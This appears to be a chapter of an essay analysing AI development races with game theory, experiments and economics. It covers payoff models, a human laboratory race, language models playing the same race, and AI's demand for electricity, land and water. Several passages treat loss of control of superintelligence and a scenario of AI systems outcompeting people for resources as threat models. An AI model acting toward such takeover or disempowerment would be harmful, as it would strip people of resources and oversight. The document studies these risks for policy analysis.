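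The formula Δ/e is also relevant to a popular argument for racing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay well ahead of China, partly because it could then use some of its lead to improve safety. In the model, a larger lead does allow more safety. With e at 1, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.5 leaves 50 percent. But the lead in the model is random, whereas a government that tries to build one gives its rival a reason to catch up. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would let the lead grow without starting a preventive war, and that an American government would want to use the lead for safety. They doubt the second assumption in particular, since the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence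 would do what people intend.

In this simplified model, teams choose only once, can't make agreements and always lose speed by adding safety. If some safety work also makes a system more useful, as Zvi argued when discussing the labs' underinvestment in safety, the equilibrium would be less bleak than these numbers indicate.

### The size of the prize

In Armstrong's model, the teams are already racing. Whether a state should enter a race depends on what winning brings. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, models the payoffs of that choice. Rendall and colleagues cite it on whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else.

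Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma can depend on how long a lead would last, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state loses 1 point by racing and, if it races alone, takes 4 points from its rival. It then gets 3 from racing alone, 0 from joint restraint, −1 from joint racing and −4 from restraint alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the rival can copy the leader's system within months, so that racing alone takes only half a point from the rival. A state then gets −0.5 from racing alone, −1 from joint racing and −0.5 from restraint alone, while joint restraint still gives 0. Restraint is now the dominant strategy, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments with the same goals can therefore be playing different games if they disagree about how long a lead would last, and a government that expects a lasting lead will race even if it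 is wrong.

### One budget, more firms

The number of companies competing to build AI could matter even if their total resources stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of the pool to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

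The effect also appears in a much simpler model than theirs. Suppose n firms have equal budgets, and each puts a share v into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed, and the winner avoids disaster with probability 1 − v. Only a safe win is worth anything. In equilibrium each firm puts a share

v = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

into speed, which is 33 percent with two firms, 44 percent with five and almost 50 percent with fifty. The industry's total budget is the same in each case. A firm with many rivals is less likely to be the one whose safety matters, and can take more of the race from others by speeding up.

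In the full model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Firms in markets below this size expect to gain from achieving AGI, while firms in larger markets race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the critical size the market is on. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce that risk in one market and increase it in another.

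Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, regulation of resources, ways for firms to commit themselves and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some environments. Mergers are a natural response to the result about fragmentation, but they have the same drawback as giving a shared pasture to one owner. The merged firm may act more carefully, but it may also keep most of the gains.

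### People in a laboratory race

All these models assume that players work out their best replies. To see what people do, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which they released in July 2026. They recruited participants online and paired them anonymously. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each, which gives nine rounds on average. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Each round also paid a few points:

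| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones, so a single round is a deadlock game. At the end of the race, the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk p multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe. A player who loses the race faces no such risk. The value of p was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

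Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe earn 9 points each and split the prize, for a total of 59 each. Two players who are always unsafe earn 18 each and split the prize, but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p, so each expects 68(1 − p). Joint safety is better if p is above 9/68, or about 13 percent.

A player who switches to always unsafe while the rival stays safe wins the whole prize and earns 2.4 a round, which is worth 121.6(1 − p) on average. This is more than the 59 from staying safe only if p is below about 51 percent. But the player can also choose unsafe once and safe from then on, which wins the race by half a step and keeps the risk of a setback small.

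| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Unsafe once against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | about 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | about 102 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | about 97 |

If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, none of the three groups would have been in a prisoner's dilemma, which requires a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 percent. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, the whole race is still a deadlock, and at 60 and 90 percent it is a stag hunt. Once players can vary their choices, they can gain from a single unsafe round at every risk level, so unconditional safety is never an equilibrium.

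Participants in the experiment tended to respond to their rival's last move, so Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed two strategies that copy it, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Among the four strategies, always playing unsafe is the only equilibrium when the risk of a setback is 10 or 60 percent. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. An always-unsafe player who meets such a copier wins the race by half a step but expects only about 12 points because of the likely setback, while the copier keeps 16.6.

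People didn't follow this pattern. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main regressions use 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. They chose unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. The data supported neither of the two main predictions the experimenters had registered in advance. People didn't choose unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their attitude to risk, measured beforehand by having them pick one of six gambles, didn't predict how often they chose unsafe.

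The group with a 10 percent risk did play unsafe more often in a direct comparison, but the experimenters added it after seeing the first results, and its mix of nationalities was different. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in play between the groups is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

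After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose unsafe as after the rival chose safe. This looks like tit for tat, but some of it may come from differences between pairs. The experimenters had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that type, the odds were only about a third higher after an unsafe move by the rival, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

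The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. In the raw averages, players who were behind chose unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In the fullest regression, after rounds in which both players had chosen safe, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result is significant only if the regression includes each player's first choice. If a player had just chosen unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so players who are more willing to choose unsafe tend to be in the lead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and don't establish causes.

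They also simulated a population whose members tend to copy more successful strategies. A later paper that both men co-wrote reports that, with strong copying, the rate of unsafe play is 99 percent at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. These rates are nothing like the human results. The simulation comes closest to the human results when copying is so weak that players respond only loosely to their payoffs, adopting a strategy worth 50 points more only 62 percent of the time.

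The experiment has two larger gaps as a test of the arms-race argument. First, every participant had a rival, so it can't show whether competition made anyone act less safely than they would have alone. Second, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in Armstrong's model and in fears about superintelligence, a careless winner endangers everyone. If participants had faced that shared danger, they might have shown more restraint, or more anger at a rival who showed none.

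### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, put language models into this race under the same rules, with each model playing against itself. The main comparison covered seven models. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. For five of the models, the paper also gives rates over whole races at each level of risk. The human figures below leave out the first round.

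| Unsafe choices (%) | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 10% | 12.3 | 57.7 | 64.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Risk 60% | 15.1 | 49.6 | 55.8 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 80.1 |
| Risk 90% | 14.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 69.9 |

As the risk rose, the Gemini models became safer by much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average of 33 percent unsafe choices implies that it also chose safe at 60 percent risk. At each level, its usual choice was the one that earns more if both players make it every time. A player facing an exact copy of itself should choose this way, because the copy will make the same choice, but the results can't show whether the model reasoned like this. The human players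 faced strangers, so they couldn't rely on that argument.

A model can come close to the human average, as GPT-5.4-nano did, without playing like a person. Pham and colleagues grouped all players' first five rounds by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven. GPT-5-nano kept to three of them 95 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 kept to two, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none. A simple classifier trained to identify the player from five rounds recognised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97 percent of the time but people only 33 percent, because different people resembled different models. This is a serious problem for using models as stand-ins for rival governments or companies, because a simulated race between copies of one model leaves out most of the variety that makes a real rival hard to predict.

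It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Larger models may well do better, but most of the seven were also small, cheap versions.

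In races with more than two players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 83 and 87 percent. Adding players to the game also changes the payoffs for each round, so this doesn't refute Armstrong's result about the number of teams.

The instructions made a far larger difference. Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from cautious to keen. Going from the most cautious to the keenest raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, their own attitude to risk made almost no difference. A model's rate of unsafe play in such a race may therefore be weaker evidence about the model than about whoever wrote its instructions.

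## Whether a shared risk of catastrophe removes the incentive to race

Many people in AI fear a disaster that, unlike the setbacks in the laboratory race, would destroy the careless developer, its rivals and everyone else. This fear underlies an objection to calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that could destroy itself by racing has a reason to hold back even without promises or penalties. If that reason is strong enough, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, and the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

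### From a small risk to a large one

Suppose each of two developers gains 4 points by racing, each loses 40 if there is a disaster, and every developer that races adds a probability p of disaster. If p is 7.5 percent, a developer racing alone expects 4 − 3 = 1 point. Its rival expects to lose 3 points, because holding back doesn't protect it from the disaster. The table uses these invented numbers to show one developer's payoffs as p rises.

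| Believed probability of disaster | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% per racer | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Deadlock |
| 7.5% per racer | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% per racer | −2 | 0 | −8 | −6 | Holding back is dominant |
| 15% in total, whether one or both race | −2 | 0 | −2 | −6 | Stag hunt |

When p, the risk of disaster, is below 5 percent, both developers are better off if both race. Between 5 and 10 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so a moderate risk creates the dilemma here. The risk removes the dilemma only above 10 percent.

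In the last row, a second racer adds no danger, which might be the case if the danger came from the technology existing at all, whoever built it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) applies the same four cases to a game about letting AI systems build their successors, and suggests that the right model is probably somewhere between risks that add up and risks that don't.

If the rival is certain to race, a developer in the last row gains 4 points by racing too, whether a disaster would subtract 40 points or 4,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning to a race where the winner takes nearly everything, and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect whether a player deploys. A larger catastrophe only enlarges what the paper calls the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

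But a worse disaster does deter racing, unless the developers are almost certain that somebody will race anyway. With the numbers in the last row, a developer does better by holding back if it is more than 67 percent sure that its rival will hold back too. If the disaster took away 400 points instead of 40, the developer would need to be only about 7 percent sure.

### Two arguments that racing defeats itself

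In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, then revise them by changing one belief at a time. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Belief added at each step | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
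| A race is more dangerous than advocates think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation would bring large benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

They point out that making AI do what its designers intend would prevent a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but not deliberate misuse or a preventive war. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

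They doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate all the others. A lead of one generation may not be enough, and rivals could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centres that run it. Adding this belief makes racing alone worth no more than joint restraint, so racing is no longer strictly dominant. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race. Only the last revision produces a stag hunt, in which a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is more than one third.

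In these tables, adding the danger of a race leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt only when the benefits of cooperation are included, and sceptics doubt that states can obtain them. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may have conceded too much by applying the danger only to joint racing, since a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If that possibility lowered the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5, the game would be a stag hunt without any assumption about cooperation.

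They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They consider that certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against racing from the main assumptions used to support it, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, because its nuclear deterrent might not work afterwards. The leading state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could keep an enormous project secret, or if its rivals thought they might still win, in which case its own victory wouldn't be assured.

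If a state lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces, the system would threaten that state too. Even if the state kept control, whoever ran the system might escape democratic checks. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer joint restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to anyone who describes superintelligence as all-powerful when discussing the prize but as an ordinary technology when discussing the danger. But it doesn't establish that the danger is greater than the prize, because they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government that put the chance at 1 percent, and expected its rivals to back down rather than attack, could accept their assumptions and still race. The argument is also weaker against a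 government that wants dominance for its own sake.

### How bad losing control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), calculates when a moratorium would be in a state's own interest. Dung is one of the seven authors, and two others belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses may still win, and does so safely.

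For each state, winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a loss of control by either state is worth −C. If W is 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and C is the gap in value between defeat and loss of control divided by the gap between victory and defeat.

For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to a pair of thresholds. Pausing is the best response to a pausing rival if

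C ≥ W(1 − e^(−b)) / 2k − 1,

and to a racing rival if

C ≥ (1 − k)W(e^b − 1) / 2k − 1.

Here k is the 15 percent risk, and σ measures how random the outcome is. Their ratio, b = k/σ, measures how much racing improves the odds of winning.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Randomness (σ) | Joint pause is an equilibrium if C is at least | Pausing is dominant if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
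| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If C is too low for a joint pause to be an equilibrium, two equal states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between the two thresholds, they are in a stag hunt. Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, in which the leader pauses and the other state races. If W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, this situation arises when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is likely to win without taking the risk, but the other state has little chance of winning unless it races.

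A government that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as losing control puts C at 0, so it races in every row of the table. Only a far worse disaster would deter a government that thinks the risk is tiny. If racing improved the odds as much as in the first row but carried a risk of only 1 percent, a joint pause would be an equilibrium only if C were about 38 or more. Someone who thinks losing control could mean extinction may put C even higher than that, but not every government will.

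The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas one of the states always wins, so σ measures uncertainty about which one, although they also describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and cite open letters, polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The United States is a doubtful example, since President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

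### Two firms and a safety threshold

In all these games the players choose once. Real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any government making them. Their model works as follows:

1. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
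2. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate g, which is between 0 and 1.
3. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate that may grow with the distance.
4. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
5. Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α is larger than β and both are positive. The firm's own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both raises it.

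Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they both advance at speed g and stay safe. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so with a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the firms face a hazard rate. Suppose it is a constant λ. Each unit of current profit is then worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

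Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if the hazard rate λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, the hazard rate must be at least 10 percent a year. If the hazard grows as the firms move further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give joint racing the same value as it has under the growing hazard.

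This calculation compares both firms slowing with both racing. A firm that slows alone is in a worse position. If it is level with its rival or behind, slowing doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival still moves further beyond the threshold. If it is slightly ahead, it can avoid the hazard λ for a while by advancing at speed g, but it gives up growth in its own profit at the rate (1 − g)α while its rival gets closer. Slowing against a rival that always races therefore benefits the firm only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α. When both slow, each firm also gains (1 − g)β from its rival's slower progress, so a lower hazard is enough to make slowing worthwhile.

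The next table uses the invented values g = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3, which put the cutoffs at 10 and 25 percent a year. The worth of each path is in years of current profit.

| Hazard rate while racing | Joint racing | Joint pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
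| 30% | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing |

Above 10 percent and up to 25 percent, racing can persist although both firms would earn more by pacing, a situation similar to a stag hunt. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, or 15 percentage points, so the range is wider when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits. Using other values, Fudenberg and Koh describe a firm slightly ahead that tries to set an example by pacing until its rival catches up. Because the rival keeps racing, the firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit instead of the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. This small difference is enough to make the firm race.

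At a hazard rate of 5 percent, the two firms have no coordination problem because both do better by racing, even though a disaster is more likely than not within 14 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took the public's losses into account.

Suppose both firms pace but threaten to race forever if either one races, which is the grim trigger strategy of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The threat can therefore keep the firms out of the bad equilibrium when the hazard is in the middle range, but it can't make them pace when the hazard is below that range.

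The starting point also matters. If both firms are already beyond the threshold, pacing requires them to pause until safety catches up, and their existing systems remain dangerous while they wait. With the values in the table and a hazard rate of 20 percent, two level firms do better to pause if the wait is no longer than about 1.6 years, and to race on if it is longer. A plan to pace can therefore come too late to be in the firms' interest, even though the danger hasn't changed.

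### Progress that rivals can't see

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to generate profit and risk. During the lag, a firm can race while its rival paces. The rival can respond by racing too once it finds out, but a lag of L years still gives the cheater a permanent lead of (1 − g)L.

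With the values above and a hazard rate of 12 percent, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is at most about eight months. At 15 percent the limit is 1.8 years, and at 20 percent it is 4.6 years. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable however long the lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm with a lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten or remove the lag.

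In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals' capabilities could make a race more dangerous. This is because their teams choose once and can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, so each has a reason not to speed up first.

The model has only two firms, and both know the hazard rate, whereas real developers disagree about it. Suppose one firm believes the rate is 5 percent and the other believes it is 20 percent. The first races whatever the second does. Against a rival that is certain to race, the second would slow down only if it believed the rate was above 25 percent, so it races too.

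In the model, safety also advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. They can't spend more on it, and studying more capable systems doesn't speed it up. Advocates of racing often argue that advanced systems do speed up safety research, because researchers need to study them and can use them as assistants. If they are right, the model overstates the benefit of pacing, but it understates that benefit if racing draws researchers away from safety.

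### Why labs race so fast

The upper cutoff is higher than the lower one because a firm gains from its rival's restraint, but Fudenberg and Koh don't measure how much each motive contributes to a race. Gan (2026) tries to measure this for three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

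Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard of the whole period before a lab would accept it. The answer has three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Reduction required (percentage points of total hazard) |
|---|---|
| Discounting, because later profits are worth less | 0.25 |
| The lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50 |
| The contest, because arriving earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |
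| Total | 8.3 |

Labs under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would accept any month of delay that cut the hazard by at least 0.25 points, because the prize goes to one of them whenever they finish. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so even without a contest it would require 0.75. The contest raises this to 8.3. In the calibrated model, the results are:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
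|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only its share of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Either change on its own nearly stops the race, because the two motives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same private gain, including a better chance at the prize. The contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule therefore depends on which motive Gan removes first. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, for an average of 65 percent.

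These figures are illustrations, and the contest's large role follows partly from the model's assumptions. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then makes the contest just intense enough to explain why they would do so at such a risk. If the labs thought the risk was lower, a less intense contest would explain the same choice. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Below about 12 percent, the other two motives would be enough to make the labs race at least as fast. The same speed could therefore come from fierce competition or from optimism about the danger, and the model gives no way to distinguish the two.

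When one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Unlike the other users of the shared pasture, these two labs don't offset one participant's restraint by doing more themselves, but one lab slowing alone still achieves only 27 percent of what the common rule would.

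Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them, so each would weigh the whole hazard against its own gain. They would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Gan adds that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing also helps foreign rivals.

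The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by speeding up. It could still make the race safer. If audits led every lab to raise its spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even if the labs put all the rest into capability. With the same spending on safety, a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. A fall of 21 points would be a large benefit from a voluntary agreement, but the accord doesn't require any particular level of spending on safety, and Gan doesn't estimate how much difference its audits would make.

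## Resource depletion by AI systems

AI that never causes a disaster still needs electricity, land, water and chips, and people need most of these too. Critics sometimes call the resulting competition a tragedy of the commons, but that term applies to resources that are hard to stop people from using, and much of what AI uses doesn't fit that description. If one customer buys all the bread in a shop, none is left for anyone else, but the bread isn't a commons because the baker can refuse to hand it over without payment.

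### Commons and markets

| Resource | Can someone keep users out? | Does one user's take leave less for others? | How users get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and land | Yes | Yes | They pay the owner |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | They pay by the unit |
| Spare capacity on the grid | Yes | Yes | Often by joining a queue |
| Groundwater | With difficulty | Yes | In some places, by drilling a well |
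| The air, as a dump for carbon dioxide | Only by law | Yes | Free in many places |
| Text on public websites | Partly | No, but the servers have limits | Mostly free |

Electricity gets the most attention. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of all electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. The share is higher in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in a 2024 report for the Department of Energy, put it at 4.4 percent in 2023 and expected between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Both estimates include data centres that do no AI work.

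Demand on this scale can hurt households without depleting anything. Suppose a town's power plants produce 100 units, which households buy at 10 cents each. A data centre arrives and bids the price up to 12 cents, so households buy only 90 units and the data centre buys the other 10. Households lose about $1.90, mostly because they pay more for what they still buy. The owners of the power plants gain $2.00, and the data centre gains too, since it chose to buy at the higher price. Nobody has wasted any electricity, and the outcome is Pareto-efficient. The households can still object to how the gains and losses are distributed. The owners could compensate them in full, but nothing obliges them to.

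Something like this has happened in PJM, the grid that serves about 65 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that customers would pay for one year's guaranteed capacity. Prices don't reflect every cost, though. If a utility builds a power line for a data centre and spreads the bill over all its customers, the data centre pays only part of the cost it causes, just as the farmer who puts an extra cow on Lloyd's common bears only part of the harm.

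Spare grid capacity is closer to a commons because the rules usually require grid operators to consider everyone who applies, even though refusing a connection would be physically easy. At the end of 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage were waiting to connect to American grids, more than the capacity of all the country's existing plants. Large customers also queue for connections. In late 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, reported that they had requested more than 200 gigawatts, mostly for data centres, which was over twice the state's record demand.

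Many of these projects will never be built. When applying is cheap, a developer with one project can apply at five sites and keep whichever is approved first. If ten developers do this, the engineers have 50 applications to study instead of 10, and may have to redo some of the work whenever a developer withdraws one. A developer who applied only once would still wait behind everyone else's extra applications. A 2025 Texas law makes large customers pay at least $100,000 for the first study and disclose similar applications elsewhere in the state.

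Groundwater fits the definition better, because one landowner may pump the water that another leaves in the ground. Texas landowners can generally pump the water under their land even if doing so dries up a neighbour's well, though local districts may set limits. American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, by the laboratory's estimate, which is less than the country's farms draw for irrigation in a day. But aquifers are local, so a few large users could exhaust one without noticeably changing the national total.

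Of the resources that AI systems use, the atmosphere comes closest to an open-access commons. The International Energy Agency put the emissions from data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.5 percent of the world total from burning fuel. Where emitting is free, the atmosphere is open access, and nearly all the harm from each tonne falls on people other than the emitter. In the European Union it is closer to managed property, because power plants need tradable permits to emit and the number of permits is limited. A plant that burns more gas for a data centre therefore has to buy permits that somebody else could have used.

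Online text fails the test in a different way, since a model can read an article without using it up. The scarce resource is server capacity. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which programs collecting training data sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went down. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots produced 65 percent of its most expensive traffic but only about 35 percent of its page views.

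People may also stop contributing new writing to public sites. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that posting on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. This is a public goods problem rather than overuse of a stock, because people are contributing less to a resource that everybody, including AI developers, can use.

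### Outbid for land and energy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a possible future in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, raising prices until many people can't afford necessities even though total output is growing. If AI also uses these resources more productively than people do, their owners will have a reason to shift them to AI use.

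Both steps work through prices, so this is the market mechanism and not a tragedy of the commons. The difference affects who gains. On Gordon's open fishing ground, extra boats used up the rent. When AI firms bid for land, the landowner collects the higher rent. Suppose a field grows food worth $100 a year to the families who rent it, and a data centre offers $500. If the families owned the field, they could take the $500 and buy food elsewhere. Because they rent, they lose their food supply and the landowner gets the money, though either outcome can be efficient.

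Creating property rights, a standard remedy for a commons, wouldn't help these families, since the field already has an owner. They would need a share of the land or of the income from it. The danger also depends on supply, because higher prices bring more power plants and mines but very little new land. It also requires someone with enough money to outbid people. Today's data centres can pay because people and companies buy what they produce, whereas Kulveit and colleagues have in mind an economy in which AI systems themselves command a growing share of the resources.

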